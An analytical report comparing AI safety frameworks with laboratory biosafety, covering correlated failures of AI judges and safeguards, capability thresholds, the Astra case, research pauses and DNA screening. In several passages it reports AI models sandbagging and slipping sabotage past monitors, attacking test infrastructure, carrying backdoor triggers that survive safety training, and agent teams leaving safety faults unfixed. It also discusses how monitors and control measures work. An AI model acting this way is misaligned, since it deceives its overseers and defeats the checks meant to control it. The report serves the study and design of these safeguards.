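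Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it is marking, it will mark that mistake as correct.

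Goel and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Both studies date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. If the trend has continued, current models are worse at catching one another's errors than these results suggest. METR faced an extreme version of this problem in its inquiry at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that copies of the same model had helped to produce.

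### Would alignment methods fail together?

Developers also combine several alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as intended in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven of them, including training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another model's ratings, having two models debate before a human judge, and altering the patterns inside a model that represent ideas such as honesty. It checks each method against seven conditions that might make it fail. For example, developers may reject a safe method because it reduces performance, or AI may become more capable so suddenly that a method stops working.

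They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions threaten several methods, although the methods vary a good deal. Their analysis is theoretical, and they accept that nobody can be sure how the methods would fail in new circumstances. But they cite one experimental result, from Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which a model misbehaved whenever its prompt contained a hidden trigger. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove the fault, even in combination.

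Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide. The number of methods a developer uses is therefore very weak evidence of safety unless somebody has studied how their failures are related. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour methods that fail for unusual reasons over more reliable methods that fail for the usual ones. The earlier example, in which a crude check beat a better filter, shows why.

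Some of the methods are hard to combine, however. Debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas developers usually train for abilities first. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case a particular problem, such as models resisting shutdown, becomes serious.

### When more guards means less guarding

People and AI agents can also change their behaviour because a backup exists. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States posted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Every new guard is another person who might secretly help the attackers. Guards may also become less vigilant because they expect their colleagues to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. An organisation that feels well protected may also take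 more risks. Downer thinks this contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, since NASA knew a rubber seal was unreliable but trusted the second seal behind it.

In Sagan's example, a guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) uses milder assumptions, in which each extra guard leaves the others with 85 or 95 per cent of their previous effectiveness. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

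| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each keeps 85% per extra guard | Each keeps 95% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best number of guards is two, but under the mildest assumption, adding a sixth guard does no harm. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was closest to the truth, and suggested using mock attacks to collect some.

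*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

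Teams of agents chose less safely than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from the team's results on one task.

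The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they did discover this problem, they were less likely to fix it, and some left it to another agent. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task much less well.

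The researchers then tried ways to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and caught a share of sepsis cases 32 percentage points higher than an ordinary team did.

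This supports Sagan's claim about responsibility, but it doesn't show which column of the table is right, because the team size stayed the same. Each extra agent had its own part of the program to write as well as serving as a guard, so dividing up the work may have done some of the damage. The reviewers are a closer match for guards, and they might have failed because they shared the programmers' blind spots. But the safety lead ran on the same model and did much better, so unclear responsibility probably explains more of their failure. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and used one of them to classify the transcripts, which may have introduced other shared errors.

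A weakness of having a safety lead is that the whole team depends on one agent. For dangerous work, a developer could keep the lead and add a check that doesn't rely on it.

### How to make safeguards more independent

Unlike aircraft parts, an AI system may interfere with the safeguard meant to check it. So keeping a safeguard independent includes keeping it out of the system's reach, as with the logs in the July break-in.

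Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they rely on different data. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so conditions that mislead one instrument may not affect the others. Similarly, a developer could have one monitor read an agent's written reasoning and another check only its network traffic. An agent that wrote a misleading explanation would then still have to hide its network connection from the second monitor. Safeguards also need different test cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable while making the versions more alike. If a developer improves two filters using the same list of attacks, both may miss attacks that aren't on it.

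Adding a different kind of safeguard usually helps more than adding another copy of the same one. A language model that reads requests, a fixed rule that blocks payments above a certain amount and a person who approves unusual actions are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But Knight and Leveson's experiment with students shows that different people can still find the same cases difficult. The person approving actions may also rely on the model's summary of those actions.

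Safeguards can fail together when the same people manage them. If the team that wants to release a model also controls its monitor and its human reviewers, a single decision to meet a deadline can weaken both. Giving one safeguard to another company, or to a department with its own budget, prevents this, though the two companies' models may still share errors.

Physical limits are the safeguards that depend least on the model's behaviour. If a test machine has no network connection, an agent running on it can't reach the internet, however persuasive or inventive the agent is. Laboratory containment relies on physical barriers too. But this safeguard works only while the machine stays disconnected, and many useful agents need a connection to do their jobs.

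Developers can check how independent their safeguards are by running them all on the same attacks and counting the attacks that get past every one. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion this way would take far too many tests, but the method is practical when each safeguard misses 1 per cent of attacks. In 10,000 attacks, two independent safeguards should both miss about one, compared with about eleven if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared weakness. Testers would also have to let skilled attackers adapt to all the safeguards at once, because real attackers will look for the cases that every safeguard misses.

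## Containment levels matched to danger

Strong barriers are expensive and slow people down, so a laboratory can't put them around every experiment. Biologists judge how dangerous each piece of work is and choose barriers to match. American laboratories follow *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2020), a manual from two government health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

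### From a microbe to a room

Judging the danger starts with the microbe, which NIH rules place in one of four risk groups according to how ill it makes healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Group 1 microbes don't make healthy adults ill, while Group 4 microbes are likely to cause serious or fatal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment.

The risk group is only a starting point, because the same microbe is more dangerous in some procedures than in others. A sealed tube poses little risk in a freezer, but it can release an infectious mist if it cracks in a centrifuge. The laboratory therefore considers both the microbe and the procedure before it picks a biosafety level. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

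| Level | Typical microbe | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, a sink for washing hands, no eating or drinking |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or create mist |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | A cabinet for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that always flows inwards |
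| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air, filtered exhaust, and a shower on the way out |

Suppose a university team wants to test new drugs against tuberculosis, using bacteria with an added gene that makes them glow while they are alive. The decision would go roughly like this:

1. The team looks up the bacterium, which is in Risk Group 3. It spreads through the air, and breathing in fewer than ten bacteria may be enough to infect someone.
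2. The team lists its procedures. A hospital technician can often handle a patient's sample at BSL-2, but this team will grow the bacteria in large numbers and spin them in a centrifuge.
3. With the university's biosafety officer, the team settles on BSL-3. It adds respirators, regular tuberculosis tests for staff, and sealed centrifuge cups that staff open only inside a cabinet.
4. The institutional biosafety committee reviews the plan. NIH rules require at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. Because the bacteria carry an added gene, a university that takes NIH money for this kind of research can't start until the committee approves.
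5. Supervisors check that the staff can do the work safely and that the airflow and cabinets function. They repeat the assessment when the work changes.

If the team switched to the weakened strain used in the tuberculosis vaccine, BSL-2 would usually be enough. To study the dangerous strain's DNA in an ordinary laboratory, the team would first have to kill the bacteria and show that its method kills all of them.

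### How well the barriers hold

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) reports 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes from laboratories, based on a search of journals and news reports. Half of the infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, which laboratories handle at BSL-2. Far more people, many of them students, work at BSL-2 than at BSL-3, so this doesn't mean that BSL-2 precautions are worse.

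The total is certainly too low, since Dhawan and colleagues found 712 infections in a search that ran to 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked, since three more years can hardly account for it.

Anthrax, polio and SARS accounted for three escapes each. In Beijing in 2004, researchers took SARS virus out of high containment after a treatment that should have killed it. Nine people caught the disease, and the mother of one infected researcher died. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, most likely through leaking drains. The site worked at the highest containment level for animal diseases, but the organisations there had not agreed who should pay to repair the drains.

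The United States has better figures for select agents, a federal list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, because laboratories must report every loss or release. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss, and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 639 releases and 88 losses from 2004 to 2010. A "release" can be as small as a spill that might have exposed one worker. Eleven people became infected, or about one for every 58 releases. Laboratories have no such national duty to report infections with ordinary pathogens. If a student catches *Salmonella* in a practical class, the case won't be counted as a laboratory infection unless a doctor or health official traces it to the class.

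Even government laboratories had serious lapses in 2014. In June, staff at a CDC laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical, saw no growth after 24 hours and sent samples to colleagues working at lower containment levels. A week later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator. About 80 employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a government cold room in Maryland, and at least two held live virus. The CDC also revealed that its leaders had learned of the bird-flu mix-up about six weeks after the receiving laboratory discovered it.

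In all three American cases, people were wrong about what a container held or didn't know it existed. A containment level protects people only if somebody has correctly identified what is inside, which is much harder with an AI model than with a test tube.

### Thresholds for AI models

Anthropic adapted biosafety levels into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no serious danger, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

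According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the company specifies the safeguards it should have in place by then.

| Company and threshold | What the model could do | What the company should then have |
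|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security for the weights |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security during development |
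| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Attack well-protected systems with no human guidance | Safeguards during development as well as at release |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Add substantially to the risk of severe harm, for instance by helping attackers | Security to match the level, and a safety case before release |

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version, in September 2025. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below the main ones, to give warning before a model reaches them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks.

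Developers have applied higher levels to other models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology in July 2025, and in February 2026 it released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model in September. By November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

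### How Astra became "Critical"

Astra's case is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published an account at almost every stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only the goal.

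OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed only that summer, all in the software that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system into full control of the machine.

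An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews such results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders then decide, overseen by a board committee. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

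The safeguards had to deal with two dangers, the first of which was a malicious user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, strengthened its filters and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so filters and monitors have to catch the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the restrictions also hinder people defending their own systems.

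The other danger was the model itself. In the test that OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI also runs automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for monitoring inside the company's own research at about 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored.

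OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a remaining weakness. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI relies on other evidence that the model seldom tries such things unprompted. A BSL-3 laboratory would hardly accept containment that depended on how the bacteria behaved, although it has no equivalent of training a model to behave safely.

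It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the 2025 framework, it had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But some work on Astra continued in August under the stricter controls, while OpenAI was still working out its new requirements and promising to revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run, for later versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before announcing that the model was Critical. The framework called for extra safeguards even for models *forecast* to become Critical, so they should have been ready earlier, even if OpenAI could argue that the rule about halting didn't apply until it was sure Astra was Critical.

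### What the companies dropped

Anthropic has changed its policy more than any other company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. That version also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that it expected weapon-makers to get help by jailbreaking the model rather than stealing it. Even so, the change made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first used it.

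The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections in place. It recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research protect their weights against even well-resourced attackers, but it won't promise to meet that standard alone. It has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safeguards and it doesn't.

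Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects some readers to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but notes that the company could always revise the policy. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This is a fair defence of the wording, but it also implies that the original promise was weaker than it looked, and other companies' promises may be too.

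OpenAI has a similar clause. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. The 2025 revision also removed the "low" and "medium" grades, dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research. That version remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

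Biosafety levels have no clause that lets a laboratory relax its containment because another laboratory has done so. This is partly because a BSL-4 laboratory studying Ebola doesn't lose its market to a careless competitor when it closes for repairs.

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for the protections it has today, but it no longer lists the controls that future levels will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The World Health Organization had made a similar change in 2020, when it stopped organising its laboratory manual around the four biosafety levels and asked laboratories to choose precautions through risk assessment. But the WHO kept a set of core requirements for every laboratory, and AI companies have no agreed equivalent.

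### Finding out what is in the tube

An AI developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do, whereas the tuberculosis team could look up its bacterium before ordering it. A weak test will make the model look safer than it is. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. It had also planned to run tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but it couldn't reliably predict how far off that point was. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

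The tests are getting harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. It has since rewritten the threshold twice. In the July version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research probably doubles the speed of progress. Nobody could confirm the second condition until the model had already been at work for some time.

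Outside testing can help even when time is short. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes 18 days of work on a model that OpenAI released four days later. The model's biological abilities were not much greater than those of earlier models. But when the testers switched off the filters around an early version, it rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused them all. Every version had refused these requests with the full safeguards on, so ordinary use would not have revealed that the early version lacked a second layer of protection.

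Biologists sometimes face unknown microbes, and they start with stricter precautions than may prove necessary. In early 2020, laboratories grew the new coronavirus at BSL-3 while its dangers were still uncertain. A developer could likewise assume that its next model will cross the next threshold, and prepare the safeguards before training starts. Otherwise the test used to set the containment level may cause an accident, as OpenAI's hacking test did in July.

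### Who decides the level

The biosafety manual is advisory, but funding rules and the select-agent law make much of it binding, and a laboratory doesn't write its own definition of BSL-3. An AI developer usually chooses the threshold, designs the tests, grades the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure but objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders can't tell whether another company's model would get the same rating.

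The standard for safeguards is even vaguer. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. An inspector can use a puff of smoke to check whether air flows into a BSL-3 room, but has no comparable test of whether safeguards minimize a risk sufficiently.

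A university appoints its own biosafety committee, so the committee isn't fully independent. But at least two members must be outsiders, and the committee can refuse an experiment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on what rivals are doing. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewers can only comment. Adding two outsiders with a vote would be a modest change, and universities have worked with outside members for decades.

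### Copies, and work behind closed doors

A developer can't recall stolen or downloaded copies of a model, so the weights need security that serves the same purpose as a laboratory's physical containment. It has to keep out intruders as well as prevent the model from getting out. A developer planning to publish weights should judge the model by how it would behave without its filters.

The early frameworks concentrated on release, whereas a laboratory's containment level applies from the moment a culture arrives, whether or not a sample will ever leave. Before the July break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal work it considered riskiest and missed some training and testing that used tools. It now monitors all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and has isolated that work more strictly from the internet so that one break-in shouldn't open a route out. OpenAI's *Managing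 frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage, beginning with sealed-off environments during research.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company regards full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Requiring the structured documents would bring AI closer to biosafety practice, where a committee reviews a plan before work starts, though the company would still be reviewing itself.

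### If this ability, then these safeguards

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. In 2024 Karnofsky argued for what he called if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain thing. People who disagree about whether dangerous models are two years away or twenty can still agree on what to do when one arrives. The developer can prepare in the meantime, and nobody has to prove that a catastrophe is coming before taking precautions.

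Two cases give this argument some support. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra, when each company could say only that it couldn't rule out the danger. Without a threshold written in advance, the people asking for delay would have had to win the whole argument with a finished model ready for release.

The "then" half of these commitments has been weaker. OpenAI defined the Critical ability in 2025 but put off working out most of the matching safeguards, then did so in a few weeks under commercial pressure. By contrast, engineers designed BSL-4 suits before an Ebola sample reached the building. A useful commitment would name safeguards that already exist and that an outsider can check. OpenAI now has at least one such rule for its internal work. When a monitor raises its most serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it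 is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An inspector with access to the logs could check whether they followed the rule.

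## Pauses, review and controlled access for hazardous work

Containment levels determine how people do hazardous work. Biologists also have ways of deciding whether the work should happen at all, who may buy the materials, and how quickly a new product reaches the public.

| Practice | What the gate controls | Who can go round it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | A named kind of experiment | Anyone who didn't agree to stop | Agreed precautions |
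| Review of risky proposals | Public money for a project | Researchers with private money | A finding that the work won't make a microbe more dangerous |
| Screening of DNA orders | The sale of certain sequences | Customers of suppliers that don't screen | Proof of a legitimate user and purpose |
| Phased drug trials | How many people receive a drug | Doctors who prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses | Results from a smaller group |

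### A pause of seven months

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would put genes from animal tumour viruses into bacteria. Some researchers worried about accidentally creating new pathogens, but nobody knew exactly what might happen (Michigan Public, 2025). As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

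The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* reports that about 150 people attended, mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists. The participants agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

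Almost nobody at Asilomar spoke for laboratory technicians or for people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), they feared alarmist reactions and argued that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered them. The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, sent three respected scientists to Asilomar while planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. A pause among scientists could not prevent that work.

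The public got involved anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities for several months while a board of residents studied them. Legislators wanted to control the research and activists wanted to ban it, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

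NIH turned the Asilomar conclusions into rules for its grant-holders in June 1976 and began relaxing them within three years. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission. Scientists and new biotechnology companies had pressed for looser rules, but there was also evidence to support the change. In one study, government researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus did.

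### Could AI developers stop?

Biologists had several advantages when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. The technology was only a few years old, as Katja Grace points out in a study of the conference, and few laboratories could yet use it. Public agencies paid for most of the work, so a researcher who ignored the pause risked losing funding as well as damaging their reputation. Biologists also had plenty of other experiments to do. Nobody had a product to sell, and commercial interest was just beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, was founded in 1976. NIH's rules didn't bind such companies, and Congress debated several bills to cover them but passed none.

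In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed it the same month he set up a new AI company, xAI. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Those conditions are much harder to meet than the ones set in 1974, because biologists could test weakened bacteria on mice, while nobody has a comparable experiment for an AI system more capable than its testers.

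A narrow question also makes agreement easier. Scientists returned to Asilomar in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, but *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes their interests as too varied for a single focused debate like the original one. "Pausing AI" could mean pausing training, testing, internal use or release, and a developer could stop one while speeding up another.

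A single company can still pause for a specific reason. OpenAI stopped some internal work on Astra in August 2026 until it met stricter security controls, and released the model about four weeks later. A company that paused for long would lose customers, staff and investors, so Anthropic now promises to delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors.

A general pause would be hard to enforce because AI companies have no common funder that could punish one of them for carrying on, as NIH could punish a laboratory. The number of developers isn't the main obstacle, since few companies can train a frontier model and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could use the law to punish companies instead, but they would have to trust one another or find a way to check for secret training. The organisers at Asilomar left that problem off the agenda.

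### Who pays for dangerous experiments

Influenza researchers called another voluntary pause in January 2012, after two teams altered a bird-flu virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. An American advisory board had asked journals to leave out the details, but a few months later it supported publishing revised papers in full. By then the altered viruses existed and other scientists had read the results, so restricting publication could control very little.

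Biologists call this gain-of-function research, because it gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. Supporters argue that it shows which natural strains to watch and helps vaccine makers prepare. Critics reply that an accident, or someone copying the work, could start the kind of outbreak the research is meant to prevent.

In October 2014, after that year's safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government paused funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later let roughly half resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals for such work before funding them. Only a handful of proposals reached the reviewers over the next few years, partly because the funding agency chose which ones to refer.

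Universities had prepared for a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

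The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July. It bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and requires outside review of work that might turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a university team studying a livestock virus suspects that one of its experiments could make the virus harder to treat. The review would go roughly like this:

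1. The lead researcher declares in writing that the work might count as dangerous.
2. A university committee of at least five experts weighs the risks and benefits. It also helps write a plan to keep the experiment from producing a more dangerous virus.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, a single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The university committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.
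5. If the work appears to have become dangerous after all, the team stops immediately and tells the agency within 24 hours.

The review body may audit up to a quarter of declarations that a project is not dangerous. A false declaration can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. An earlier suspension of funding for all such work stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review.

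Earlier rules relied on lists of microbes, whereas this policy classifies experiments by what they might produce. It therefore covers organisms nobody has thought to list, but leaves more to interpretation. To count as dangerous, research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse people. Because researchers could lose five years of funding, cautious ones may also avoid useful work that comes close to meeting the definition.

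The easiest way to avoid these rules is to use private money. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The ban also excludes purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will watch developments in AI but not prohibit its use in hazardous biology. The review therefore begins when somebody proposes to make the organism. That timing makes sense for physical danger, but a design is much easier to copy than a virus, and the policy also counts harmful information as a possible consequence.

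### Holding back a model

AI developers make similar decisions about their own work, usually without an outside body that can refuse permission. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already released their own copy of the full-sized model in August, which shows that withholding a model gains time only until someone else can build a similar one.

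Giving the weights to selected people is riskier still. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online.

Because nobody can withdraw published weights, developers need evidence about a model's risks before they release it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even the altered model stayed below the company's High threshold. Like the new biology policy, this approach bases the assessment on what something could become. OpenAI consulted outside experts, but it set the threshold and made the decision itself. People who download the model can also use retraining methods that didn't exist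 in 2025.

### Checking the order and the customer

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. In 2002, scientists in New York used DNA made this way to build working poliovirus. Four years later, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, which was harmless by itself. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how DNA companies responded with voluntary checks.

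A careful DNA synthesis company checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins, and an expert looks at any match. If the expert confirms the match, the company asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. These questions are usually easy for a vaccine researcher at a known institute to answer, but not for someone without a laboratory.

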